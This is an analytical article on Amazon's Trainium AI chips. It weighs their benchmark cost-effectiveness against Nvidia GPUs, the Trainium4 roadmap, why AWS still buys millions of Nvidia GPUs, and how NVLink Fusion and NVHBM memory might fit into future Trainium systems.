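### How far the result can be trusted

Amazon ran the test on its own chip, and SemiAnalysis labelled the numbers an "official preview" that may change as it continues to check them. A company that submits its own result has good reason to tune its software for the tested model first. Nvidia's engineers also optimise for AgentX, so the tuning isn't unfair, but customers who get less attention from Annapurna may get less out of the chip. The result covers only coding with one model family. It probably comes from the 64-chip system rather than the 144-chip one, because Chen and colleagues identify the machine by the smaller system's codename.

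The comparison left out Vera Rubin, which is a bigger limitation for judging AWS's plan. GB300 is the right match for Trainium3 by age, but many of the 2 million GPUs will be Rubins. Chen and colleagues also exclude Vera Rubin when they rank Trainium3 first. Faisal reported that Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard put Vera Rubin at 3.3 times Trainium3's tokens per dollar. If that ratio and Trainium3's lead over GB300 both hold at the same speed, Vera Rubin is about 7.5 times as cost-effective as GB300.

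Nvidia has advertised a much larger gain. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin's cost per token was 1/35 of GB300's in Nvidia's measurements of agentic coding sessions. The gain is probably that large only for very fast service, where GB300 performs poorly. Even the smaller 7.5-fold gain would put Nvidia's newest system well ahead of Trainium3 on cost, despite the difference in margins.

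Amazon's best-known claim for Trainium is also more modest than the AgentX result. When AWS put Trainium2 on general sale in December 2024, it advertised 30–40% better price-performance than its instances with Nvidia's H200 GPUs, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has since repeated the range to investors. That means 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work per dollar, so a job that costs $100 on GPUs would cost $71 to $77 on Trainium, compared with $44 to $51 at AgentX's ratios.

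Amazon's claim and SemiAnalysis's estimate can both be right, because Amazon's is about the prices AWS charges customers for an older chip, while SemiAnalysis estimates what the chips cost their owner. AWS decides how much of its saving to pass on, so a customer comparing rental prices may well find a gap closer to Amazon's range. At Trainium3's launch, Amazon said that several customers had cut their costs by "up to 50%", but it didn't say which alternatives it was comparing against or what jobs the customers were running.

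### Training

AgentX only measures inference, and Trainium has a weaker record in training. A company that serves a finished model can spend weeks adapting it to a chip, because the model's design changes slowly. Researchers try many new designs and need software that can run all of them. Nearly all researchers write their code in PyTorch, a programming framework, and run it on Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

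Until recently, PyTorch reached Trainium through an intermediate system called XLA. PyTorch normally carries out each instruction as it comes, so a researcher can stop and inspect the result. XLA instead collected instructions and compiled them in a batch, and researchers had to add markers to their code to trigger each run. XLA also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among many chips, so someone moving from a GPU had to relearn how to write a training program.

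AWS has replaced this with TorchNeuron, which runs PyTorch directly. In theory, adapting a GPU program now mainly means replacing the word "cuda" with "neuron". SemiAnalysis's engineers tried it on Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, call the experience great, but they report "a couple of bugs" and describe the software as nowhere close to CUDA in maturity. The engineers did prefer one tool, Neuron Explorer, to Nvidia's equivalent. It shows programmers what each engine is doing and where time is being lost. AWS uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing, which ought to help it catch faults sooner.

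Some of Trainium3's difficulties are in the hardware. Annapurna doubled the speed of 8-bit arithmetic over Trainium2 but did not speed up 16-bit arithmetic, which most people still use for training. The chip's grid of arithmetic units for 16-bit numbers is only a quarter the size of the one for 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's GPUs run 16-bit arithmetic at about half their 8-bit speed, and a Trainium3 has roughly a quarter of a Blackwell Ultra's 16-bit speed. It costs about 45% as much per hour, so it would be the more expensive choice for 16-bit training if both chips reached the same share of their peak speed. Expert teams can avoid the problem by training in 8 bits.

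The share of peak speed a team reaches also depends on its programmers. AWS claimed at launch that ordinary PyTorch code reached 43% of the 16-bit peak on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 20–30% on a mixture-of-experts model. It claimed that code written by hand for the chip's engines reached about 60% on dense models and more than 40% on the mixture-of-experts model. On those figures, hand-written code gets about 40% more dense-model training from the same hardware, but few organisations have people who can write it.

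At launch, Trainium3 was also inconvenient for small experiments. Its software presented each chip as four or eight separate devices with at most 36 GB of memory each, so researchers had to split even fairly small models across devices. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra appears as a single device with 288 GB. AWS planned to let researchers use a whole Trainium3 as one device by mid-2026.

### Trainium3SR

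On 1 December 2026 AWS introduced Trainium3SR, a system for customers who want very fast answers. It combines Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps its data in SRAM rather than in separate memory stacks. Trainium3 processes the prompt and the SRAM chip generates the answer (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Nvidia pairs its Rubin racks with Groq 3 LPX racks for much the same reason.

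Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its new open model. Ergo writes 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the hardware has to read about 27.5 GB for every token, which comes to 11 terabytes per second at the lower speed and 60 at the higher one. The second figure is more than the combined memory speed of 12 Trainium3s, and dividing each token's work among that many chips adds delays of its own. (Some programs reduce the reading by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together.)

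The disadvantage of SRAM is that it takes up far more silicon per bit than high-bandwidth memory, so a system needs many chips to hold a large model. The 2,200 tokens per second is a peak speed for a model that Amazon designed together with the hardware. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and AWS says it will add capacity over the coming months.

### Trainium4

AWS expects systems with Trainium4 to enter production in the second half of 2027. It raised two of its targets for the chip between December 2025 and December 2026.

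| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 target, December 2025 | Trainium4 target, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 2.52 petaflops | at least 6 times (15) | 10 times (25) |
| FP8 speed | 2.52 petaflops | 3 times (7.6) | no new figure in Garman's speech |
| Memory speed | 4.9 TB per second | 4 times (20) | 5 times (24.5) |
| Memory | 144 GB | twice (288 GB) | twice (288 GB) |

The earlier memory capacity figure comes from Patel and colleagues, and the other 2025 targets come from Amazon. According to Haranas, Garman said in his December 2026 speech that chip-level performance was exceeding AWS's projections.

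The tenfold gain is for FP4, which Trainium3 runs no faster than FP8. Amazon's original targets implied that Trainium4 would run FP4 twice as fast as FP8, so a factor of two in the sixfold gain came from a speedup that Nvidia's GPUs already have. If that ratio still holds, Trainium4 will have five times Trainium3's FP8 speed and be worth about 6.4 H100s, up from 3.8 under the original FP8 target. Nvidia's Rubin, already on sale, is worth 8.8.

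Trainium4 will also use trellis coding to make 4-bit numbers more accurate. This method chooses the codes for a series of numbers together instead of rounding each one separately. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) puts the resulting precision at 98% of the theoretical limit. If the method works that well on real models, customers could use the faster 4-bit format for more of their work.

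Trainium4's power use is harder to judge. Garman said that the chip would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, but a chip with ten times the speed and twice the efficiency would draw five times as much power, so AWS may have measured efficiency on something other than peak FP4 speed. According to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), AWS has used AI agents to save power. They ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's circuits in less than a week, work that used to take months, and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient.

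Rubin Ultra should be Trainium4's main rival by the second half of 2027. If its ratio of dense to sparse speed matches Rubin's, a Rubin Ultra will have about 70 petaflops of dense FP4, nearly three times Trainium4's target, and three and a half times the memory. Amazon plans to make up for this by using more chips. 智东西 reports that a single Trainium4 system will link up to 1,152 of them, which would give it about 29 exaflops of FP4, against roughly 10 for a rack of 144 Rubin Ultras. That system would use eight times as many chips as the rack, so Trainium4 will again have to be much cheaper per chip to beat Nvidia on cost.

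## Why Amazon buys Nvidia's chips while selling its own

Amazon says its own Trainium chips do more work per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis's tests support that for at least one kind of work. Yet between March and August 2026, AWS raised its announced plans for Nvidia GPUs from about 1 million to about 3 million.

Even with the tripling, AWS seems to be planning to buy Nvidia GPUs at about the same rate as before, although each new one is much faster. Amazon (2026) reported with its first-quarter results that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. That leaves roughly a million others, presumably almost all from Nvidia. The March and August plans together cover a little over 3 million GPUs from 2026 through 2028, which is also about a million a year.

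Amazon is also still adding accelerators. In October, Jassy told investors that AWS was installing one about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That comes to about 2.25 million a year. If a million of those are Nvidia's, Trainium still makes up about 55% of the total.

Chip counts overstate Trainium's share of AWS's new computing power, though. A Trainium2 has about 0.65 times the computing power of an H100, while a Blackwell has about 2.5 times. Suppose AWS took in 1.1 million Trainiums and 1 million Blackwells in the year to April. Trainium then supplied only about 22% of the new computing power if all the Trainiums were Trainium2s, or about 30% if half were the newer Trainium3. Either way, AWS got most of its new AI computing power from Nvidia.

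### Who uses which chips

Two AI companies account for most of the Trainium capacity that Amazon has described publicly. One is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2025 Amazon announced the launch of Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for building and running Claude. Six months later Amazon said Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips. Amazon's first-quarter results don't include a price for the deal, but Belcourt, a site with machine-written summaries of earnings calls, puts it at more than $100 billion.

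The other is OpenAI, which uses both kinds of chip. In November 2025 it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. It has since committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium. In his 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders, Jassy valued OpenAI's latest commitment at over $100 billion.

| Customer | Chips | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium2 | nearly 500,000 chips | launched by October 2025 |
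| Anthropic | Current and future Trainium | up to 5 gigawatts, reportedly over $100 billion | announced April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | hundreds of thousands, $38 billion over seven years | signed November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Trainium | about 2 gigawatts, in a commitment of over $100 billion | ramps up from 2027 |

Amazon has promised these two customers up to 7 gigawatts of Trainium capacity in total. At the density on Nvidia's product page, 2 million Rubins would need about 5 gigawatts, so the Trainium commitments exceed the entire August plan in power. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's 5 gigawatts is an upper limit and Amazon has not said when it will all be running.

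Trainium's other customers appear to be much smaller, though Amazon gives no sizes for them. In July Amazon (2026) named Uber, Pinterest and several start-ups, including Poolside, TwelveLabs and Decart. Amazon has since agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of Decart's technology and team, so Decart is now largely an Amazon operation rather than an outside customer.

### The size of Amazon's chip business

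Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In February 2026 it reported over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor. The figure was over $20 billion by April and over $25 billion by July. The April figure also included Nitro, the cards that manage Amazon's servers, so the business didn't necessarily double between February and April. Amazon doesn't publish a figure for Trainium alone.

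All of this is rental income. Jassy estimated that if the chip business stood alone and sold this year's chips to AWS and others, its annual run rate would be about $50 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in a single quarter, an annual rate about seven times as large.

Customers have committed to far more than they are renting today. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts Trainium commitments at more than $225 billion. It isn't clear how much of the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts this figure includes, but if it includes all of both, those two customers account for nearly nine tenths of it. Growth has continued since then, and 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that by October, commitments for Trainium and Graviton had risen more than twentyfold in a year.

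The saving that matters most to Amazon is on its own spending. Jassy expects Trainium, at scale, to save "tens of billions" of dollars of capital expenditure a year and to make Amazon's operating margin on inference several percentage points higher than if it relied on other companies' chips.

Chip prices give a rough check on the first claim. According to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), SemiAnalysis puts a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000 and a comparable Nvidia GB200 at about $53,000. Suppose Amazon installs a million Trainium3s in a year:

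- If each one replaces a GPU, Amazon saves $28 billion to $33 billion.
- If it takes two to replace a GPU, Amazon avoids buying only 500,000 GPUs. It saves $1.5 billion to $6.5 billion.

In the AgentX inference test, one Trainium3 did about as much work as one GB300 GPU. Going by the chips' specifications, though, it takes two Trainium3s to match the GPU's 8-bit speed. Jassy's estimate is therefore believable for inference, but much less so for work that depends on raw arithmetic, including a lot of training. The estimate also leaves out buildings, power and networking.

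Amazon may be spending so much on Nvidia's GPUs because customers want them, because it can't get enough of its own Trainium chips, or because AWS couldn't compete without them.

### Customers who want Nvidia

Amazon says it offers Nvidia's chips alongside its own to give customers a choice. Jassy wrote that AWS "will always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA", and in August Amazon presented the additional GPUs as a complement to Trainium, with some customers using both together.

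CUDA is a major reason customers choose Nvidia. PyTorch spares most researchers from programming the chip directly, but it calls thousands of small programs, known as kernels, that each carry out one operation. Nvidia and its users have spent almost two decades writing and tuning kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. A company that has added its own kernels to speed up a model has to rewrite them for Trainium, check that the model still gives the same results, and then find out why it runs slowly. Its engineers probably know Nvidia's debugging tools and would have to learn Amazon's.

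A company can also move CUDA code from AWS to another cloud, or to its own machines, as long as they have Nvidia GPUs. Trainium has so far been available only from AWS, so a company that adapts its software to Trainium has less bargaining power with Amazon.

Moving to Trainium costs about the same whether a customer rents ten chips or ten thousand, while the saving grows with use. If Trainium2 cuts a customer's bill by 23%, the low end of Amazon's claim, and the move takes $500,000 of engineers' time, a company that spends $1 million a year on GPUs would need more than two years to recover the cost, while one that spends $1 billion a year would need less than a day. In two years, both chip makers will have released newer chips. Trainium's customers fit this pattern well, since the biggest by far are two of the world's biggest buyers of computing. Ron Diamant, one of Trainium's lead engineers,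 expects these customers to put a lot of work into getting the last 5% of performance out of the hardware.

The start-up Reactor is closer to an ordinary customer. It began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents, TechSpot reported. Reactor was pleasantly surprised by how fast Trainium was improving, but it still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

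This explanation is weakening as software becomes easier to move. *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October that Amazon was opening TorchNeuron to all developers and releasing it as open source. AI agents have also become good at writing the low-level instructions that used to require a specialist. If this continues, a library of hand-tuned CUDA kernels will be worth less in 2028 than it is now.

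Many customers also no longer choose a chip. Amazon Bedrock lets them send requests to a finished model and pay for the tokens, while Amazon picks the hardware. Jassy says most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium. Bedrock handled nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. CUDA would explain Amazon's use of GPUs for Bedrock only if the company that made the model insists on them or has tuned it only for Nvidia.

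Amazon prefers to cite its Graviton processor as the precedent for its AI chips. According to Jassy, nearly all work in the cloud ran on Intel processors until Amazon introduced Graviton in 2018, and 98% of AWS's 1,000 largest computing customers now use it. That figure counts any customer with some Graviton use, so it doesn't show how much of their work has moved. Moving ordinary software to Graviton often only requires recompiling it, which is much easier than moving AI software from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's.

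### Too few Trainiums

Perhaps Amazon would rather install Trainium but can't get enough. Jassy wrote in the same letter that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that customers had claimed nearly all of Trainium3, which had only begun shipping at the start of the year. They had also reserved "a significant chunk" of Trainium4, about 18 months before its general release. In July he said that even $220 billion of capital spending would leave Amazon without enough capacity to meet the year's demand (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

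If that's right, comparing the cost of a Trainium with the cost of a GPU is a mistake, because AWS has no more Trainiums to install in place of the last GPU it buys. Without that GPU, a space in a rack would sit empty and a customer would go to another cloud. AWS can therefore pay Nvidia's margin and still make more money than it would by not buying.

Amazon can't simply order more Trainium chips, because it and Nvidia both depend on TSMC to make their chips. TechSpot reported that Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips and AI models, told Bloomberg that getting enough supply from TSMC would be the main challenge. Nvidia committed to buying supplies years ahead, and it shipped about 13 times as much computing power as Amazon's chip business in the last quarter of 2025. By buying GPUs, AWS gets a share of the factory capacity and memory that Nvidia has already reserved.

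This explanation has two problems. Nvidia's GPUs are scarce too, so AWS has to wait for both kinds of chip. And if AWS is mainly short of buildings with electricity, the explanation fails, because a GPU takes up power that a Trainium could have used. Jassy wrote that AWS was earning money from new power capacity as fast as it could install it, which one would expect whether chips or power were the limit. DeSantis's remark about TSMC is better evidence that chips are the limit.

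Timing is a bigger problem. A shortage of Trainium3 in 2026 is a good reason to buy GPUs for 2027, but it does little to explain announcing plans for 2028, when Amazon expects Trainium4 to be in full production. Those plans make more sense if Amazon also expects to be short of Trainium4, and the early reservations suggest that it might be.

### Whether AWS could do without Nvidia

The least flattering explanation is that Amazon depends on Nvidia. Customers can rent Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, Google, Oracle and many smaller companies, so they could leave AWS if it stopped offering the newest ones. Jassy argues that companies want to run AI close to their other software and data, and that doing so leads them to buy more storage, networking and ordinary computing. If he is right, a customer who leaves AWS to get a Rubin may move the rest of its business too.

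Trainium is weakest in training and experimental research, where customers have the fewest alternatives to Nvidia. Jassy conceded in his letter that "virtually all AI thus far" had run on Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 he said that Amazon buys "a lot of Nvidia" (CRN, *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*). Even in December 2026, after the AgentX results, The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* said AWS had been a laggard in AI chips.

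Anthropic is the main counterexample. It builds and runs some of the world's strongest models on hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips, which on paper are far behind Nvidia's. So AWS can serve at least one of the most demanding customers with its own hardware. But Anthropic had years of close help from Annapurna's engineers and has Amazon as a major investor, support that AWS can't offer every customer.

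The dependence and customer-choice explanations overlap, since AWS depends on Nvidia only because customers want Nvidia, but they differ on who has the bargaining power. If GPUs are one option among several, AWS can pass on a price increase and let some customers switch to Trainium. If customers would sooner leave AWS than leave Nvidia, AWS has to accept Nvidia's prices and its own place in the queue for chips. Trainium probably helps AWS bargain even when customers don't use it, because Nvidia knows that Amazon can do part of its computing on other chips.

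Customer choice seems to best explain why AWS buys Nvidia GPUs at all, and scarcity probably explains much of how many it wants in 2027. AWS does depend on Nvidia for training and for customers with a lot of CUDA code. The case for dependence is weaker for inference, which Jassy says brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue.

### Selling Trainium to other data centres

Amazon is about to compete with Nvidia more directly. In his shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. On the second-quarter call at the end of July, he said there was a "real chance" of it (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). So Nvidia already knew when it announced the August agreement that Amazon might become a more direct competitor. In October, Jassy said Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end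 of 2027.

In December 2025, Amazon moved Annapurna Labs out of AWS and into a separate organisation under DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than to AWS's chief executive, Garman. As Xie and colleagues explain, Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account. It therefore has a reason to look for customers besides AWS, and AWS's managers have less reason to favour Trainium when a GPU would earn them more.

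The first products will be complete systems for customers' own data centres. Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium in buildings that AWS did not design and with other companies' networking equipment. DeSantis has brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's business with large companies, to work out how to sell the systems. Amazon may later sell Graviton too.

Selling Trainium outside AWS would remove one objection to it, because customers could move their software to data centres that AWS doesn't run. It would also let Amazon sell to companies that have their own buildings and power, which matters if AWS is short of both. But it wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so every Trainium sold to an outside buyer would be one that AWS can't install, at least while TSMC's capacity is limited.

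Nvidia still benefits from supplying AWS, which is a very large buyer and gives it access to customers, many of whom might otherwise try Trainium first. Nvidia also gets its links into future Trainium systems, so it can earn money even when a customer picks Amazon's chip. Amazon gets the GPUs its customers ask for and time to improve Trainium's software. Neither company has to give up its plans. Amazon takes the greater risk, because Nvidia decides which customers to supply first while its GPUs are scarce, and Amazon has no similar leverage over Nvidia.

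### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Trainium's share of new capacity would be the most useful number, if Amazon reported it in computing power or dollars as well as in chips. If scarcity is the main reason for buying GPUs, that share should rise quickly once Trainium4 is in full production, and AWS should want fewer GPUs after 2028. If customer choice is the main reason, customers who rent whole machines should keep using GPUs while Bedrock moves almost entirely to Trainium. A low share would be evidence of dependence on Nvidia only if Trainium chips were available and customers were turning them down.

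Prices would help to show whether AWS can do without Nvidia. If AWS discounted Trainium while customers were queuing for GPUs, that would be strong evidence that it can't. So would a rise in GPU rental prices if hardly any customers switched to Trainium. AWS publishes its list prices, but its largest customers negotiate their own, so outsiders would see only some of this evidence.

Amazon's sales of Trainium systems to other companies' data centres will provide another test in late 2027. If it ships those systems while AWS customers are still waiting for Trainium capacity, it will be hard to argue that AWS buys GPUs mainly because it has too few Trainiums.

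## Nvidia's links and memory inside Amazon's own chips

The agreement also covers Nvidia technology for use in Trainium. AWS had already said it would support NVLink Fusion starting with Trainium4, and in August 2026 Annapurna Labs agreed to work with NVHBM, Nvidia's custom version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Neither company has named a Trainium chip that will contain NVHBM. The largest Trainium4 system AWS has described seems to use Amazon's own links rather than Nvidia's.

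### Why a split model needs fast links

A large language model is a stack of layers, often around a hundred, and each layer works on the output of the one before. To spread a model over many chips, engineers often divide the tables of numbers inside each layer, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and the chips have to add their parts together before any can continue. In common designs they do this twice per layer.

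Suppose 16 Trainium3s share a model with 100 layers and read a prompt of 10,000 tokens. If the model represents each token as 8,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, every exchange involves 160 MB, and the prompt takes 200 exchanges. Patel and colleagues say Trainium3's scale-out speed is at most 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, and half that in most racks. The table assumes each chip sends the 160 MB once per exchange.

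| | Scale-up (NeuronLink) | Scale-out, fastest | Scale-out, most racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in each direction | 1,200 GB per second | 50 | 25 |
| One exchange | 0.13 milliseconds | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| All 200 exchanges | 27 milliseconds | 640 | 1,280 |

A model of this shape has about 77 billion parameters, so the arithmetic for the prompt would take the 16 chips at least 38 milliseconds. Communication over the scale-up links would add a tolerable delay, but on the slower scale-out network the chips would spend more than a second waiting for each other. Nvidia's H100 has a smaller gap between its two networks, but SemiAnalysis still puts its scale-up bandwidth at nine times its scale-out bandwidth, 450 gigabytes per second against 50.

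When a model writes an answer, the delay before data arrives matters more than the links' bandwidth. Each exchange for one token is only 16 kilobytes, which even the slow network can transmit in less than a microsecond. Amazon advertises a delay of just under 10 microseconds between Trainium3s, according to NAND Research's *Research Note*. At 10 microseconds each, the 200 exchanges for one token take 2 milliseconds, which would limit a user to 500 tokens per second however fast the chips calculate, unless the software produces several tokens at a time.

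### How a custom chip joins NVLink

Only Nvidia's own CPUs and GPUs could use NVLink until May 2025, when Nvidia opened it to other companies, as Briefly's *Amazon to fuse Nvidia's NVLink into Trainium4 accelerators* recounts. Nvidia describes the parts in a post about Trainium4, and they fit together like this:

1. The customer designs the accelerator, including its arithmetic units and on-chip memory, and writes the software for it.
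2. The customer puts an NVLink Fusion chiplet in the accelerator's package. This is a small die with Nvidia's technology that connects the accelerator to NVLink.
3. The chiplet connects to Nvidia's NVLink switches, which sit in their own trays in the rack. The sixth-generation switches let up to 72 custom chips reach one another directly, at 3.6 terabytes per second each.
4. The chips and switches go into a rack based on MGX, Nvidia's standard rack design. Nvidia's suppliers already make the trays, power equipment and cooling for it.

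Customers can also take Nvidia's CPUs, network cards and management software, or use as little of the platform as they like.

NVLink switches can do some of the arithmetic. In the example above, each chip could send its part of the result to the switch, which would add all 16 parts and return the sum. Nvidia (2025) rates a GB300 rack at 130 terabytes per second for ordinary exchanges and 260 for this kind of addition, presumably because adding in the switch halves the traffic.

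Nvidia also advertises up to three times the inference performance from joining 72 accelerators in one system, but that figure compares a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with machines of eight. Amazon couldn't expect the same gain from replacing NeuronLink with NVLink, because NeuronLink already joins 64 or 144 Trainium3s. The difference in link speed is also smaller than it looks, because Nvidia's 3.6 terabytes per second counts both directions. The speed in each direction is 1.8 terabytes per second, compared with 1.2 for Trainium3.

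### Stacked memory and the base die

HBM is a stack of ordinary memory dies. Trainium3 has four stacks, each 12 dies high. A base die at the bottom of each stack passes data between the memory and the accelerator. This connection is fast because it is wide. In HBM4, the current standard, it has more than 2,000 signal pins per stack, according to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026).

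Even so, memory is usually slower than arithmetic when a model writes an answer. A Trainium3 can do about 514 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Writing one token for one user takes only two operations per one-byte parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. A Trainium3 would have to process about 257 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. AWS's latest targets for Trainium4 imply the same number for a model with 4-bit parameters, because the ratio of computing speed to memory speed doubles while the size of each parameter halves.

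Each user has a separate KV cache, the data a model keeps from earlier in a conversation. The chip has to read that cache for each new token, so serving users together doesn't reduce the amount it reads for each user. Faster memory is therefore especially useful for agents, whose caches are large.

### What NVHBM changes

In a standard design, the accelerator contains the memory controller, the circuit that manages reading and writing. A wide connection links the accelerator to the base die and follows a standard set by JEDEC, an industry body, so that accelerators can use memory from different makers. Nvidia moves the controller into the base die and replaces the wide connection with a narrower, faster one of its own, which leaves more room on the accelerator for other circuits.

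Nvidia compares NVHBM with HBM4E, the next version of the standard:

| | Nvidia's claim |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth per stack | up to 30% more |
| Power used by the memory | 15% less |
| Area of the memory interface and its supporting circuits | up to 67% less |
| Area for computing on the accelerator | up to 25% more in one place, 30% in another |
| Overall performance per accelerator | 30% more |

According to Counterpoint Research, only the 67% figure follows from the number of pins, which outsiders can check. HBM4E was not yet shipping when Nvidia made the comparison, and Nvidia has not disclosed the exact baseline.

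Nvidia says the power saving would make room for up to 15,000 more accelerators in a 1-gigawatt data centre where each draws 2,000 watts. Such a site can power at most 500,000, so the gain is only 3%. Nvidia also says the 30% overall improvement combines the gains in bandwidth, area and power, but it is no larger than the bandwidth gain alone. That makes sense for work limited by memory speed, where extra arithmetic units would add little.

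Nvidia designs the base die, and memory companies will build it to order. Nvidia hasn't named them, but Counterpoint Research expects all three big makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, to take part. Samsung may have an advantage because it can make both the memory dies and the base die itself (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips*). Production could start in 2027, for Rubin Ultra. SK hynix is also in a strong position, with an estimated 60–70% of the HBM4 for Vera Rubin (The Next Web, *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race*).

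If several companies make the same base die, Amazon can buy from more than one of them without testing a different design for each. But Nvidia wants the same memory for its own GPUs, so NVHBM won't necessarily make Trainium's memory easier to get.

### What Annapurna has agreed to do

Annapurna is Nvidia's first partner for NVHBM, but according to Nvidia's announcement it has agreed only to "work with NVIDIA" on the memory. Both companies use conditional wording. Amazon wrote "would give" when describing the memory, and Nvidia wrote that NVLink Fusion "would allow" Amazon's chips and Nvidia's GPUs to work together. Nafea Bshara, a vice president of Annapurna, said the company looked forward to the work benefiting "future AWS infrastructure designs", but he didn't name a chip or a date.

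In its announcement, Nvidia names Trainium4 only as the first chip to support NVLink Fusion, but some coverage was more definite. Counterpoint Research describes the partnership as beginning with Trainium4, and the full headline of StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* describes Trainium4 as "first in line".

Starting with Trainium4 would be difficult because a chip for NVHBM needs a different layout from one for standard memory. AWS expects Trainium4 in production about a year after the August announcement, so Annapurna would have had to choose NVHBM long before it announced the partnership. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Trainium4 to have eight stacks of HBM4.

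AWS has since raised its target for Trainium4's memory speed by a quarter. With eight stacks, each would now have to deliver about 3.1 terabytes per second, compared with 2.4 for each of Rubin's. NVHBM could explain the increase, but so could faster standard memory. NVHBM still seems more likely to appear first in a later Trainium.

### Whether Trainium and GPUs would share a network

Amazon says that NVLink Fusion and NVHBM make it possible to integrate Trainium and GPUs "within a common rack-scale architecture". This could mean that both kinds of chip sit on one NVLink network and exchange data at every layer of a model, or only that AWS puts them in racks of the same design. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028* gives the more ambitious interpretation, describing a "shared, scale-up rack architecture".

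The evidence mostly points to a shared rack design. In its post about Trainium4, Nvidia says AWS can offer different chips with the same footprint, cooling and power distribution, and the scale-up system it describes connects up to 72 custom chips to one another. Converge Digest also reported that Trainium4, Graviton and EFA would share MGX racks, in clusters that mix GPUs with custom chips. Such clusters can connect the different chips over the scale-out network.

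NAND Research expected AWS to be able to mix Trainiums and GPUs within a rack, and Nvidia's technical post on NVHBM mentions integrating custom chips with GPUs. Even if the hardware allows it, splitting each layer of a model between the two kinds of chip would be awkward, because the faster chips would wait for the slower ones at every exchange and programmers would have to coordinate CUDA with Amazon's software.

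Different chips can work together without sharing a scale-up network. 智东西 reported that AWS has shown a system in which Trainium3 or Trainium4 processes each prompt and sends the resulting data to Trainium3SR over EFA. That data crosses between the two groups of chips once, rather than 200 times as in the example above, so a slower network is enough. AWS could pair Trainiums with GPUs in the same way.

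### The system of 1,152 chips

The Trainium4 system that AWS presented in December 2026 probably doesn't connect its chips with Nvidia's NVLink. AWS presented the links as NeuronLink, with twice the bandwidth of Trainium3's. That is about 2.4 terabytes per second in each direction, a third more than sixth-generation NVLink. Amazon could in theory use its own brand name for a network built on Nvidia's parts, but the speed makes that unlikely. The system also links up to 1,152 chips, 16 times the 72 in Nvidia's description of NVLink Fusion, but size alone doesn't rule out NVLink because Nvidia's product page mentions larger groups as future configurations.

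This fits a forecast that Patel and colleagues made a year earlier. They expected two versions of Trainium4, one with NVLink and one with UALink, an open standard for scale-up links that AMD, AWS and other companies developed as an alternative to NVLink. They also warned that the NVLink version might be late, because the chiplet needs extra testing and most of the Nvidia engineers with the right skills would be busy with Vera Rubin. The system due in the second half of 2027 may therefore be the UALink version, with an NVLink version to follow. AWS would still be keeping its promise to support NVLink Fusion starting with Trainium4.

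Early reports overstated how far Amazon had moved to Nvidia's technology. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* concluded that AWS had decided to build on NVLink instead of developing its own protocol and switches, but AWS appears to be doing both.

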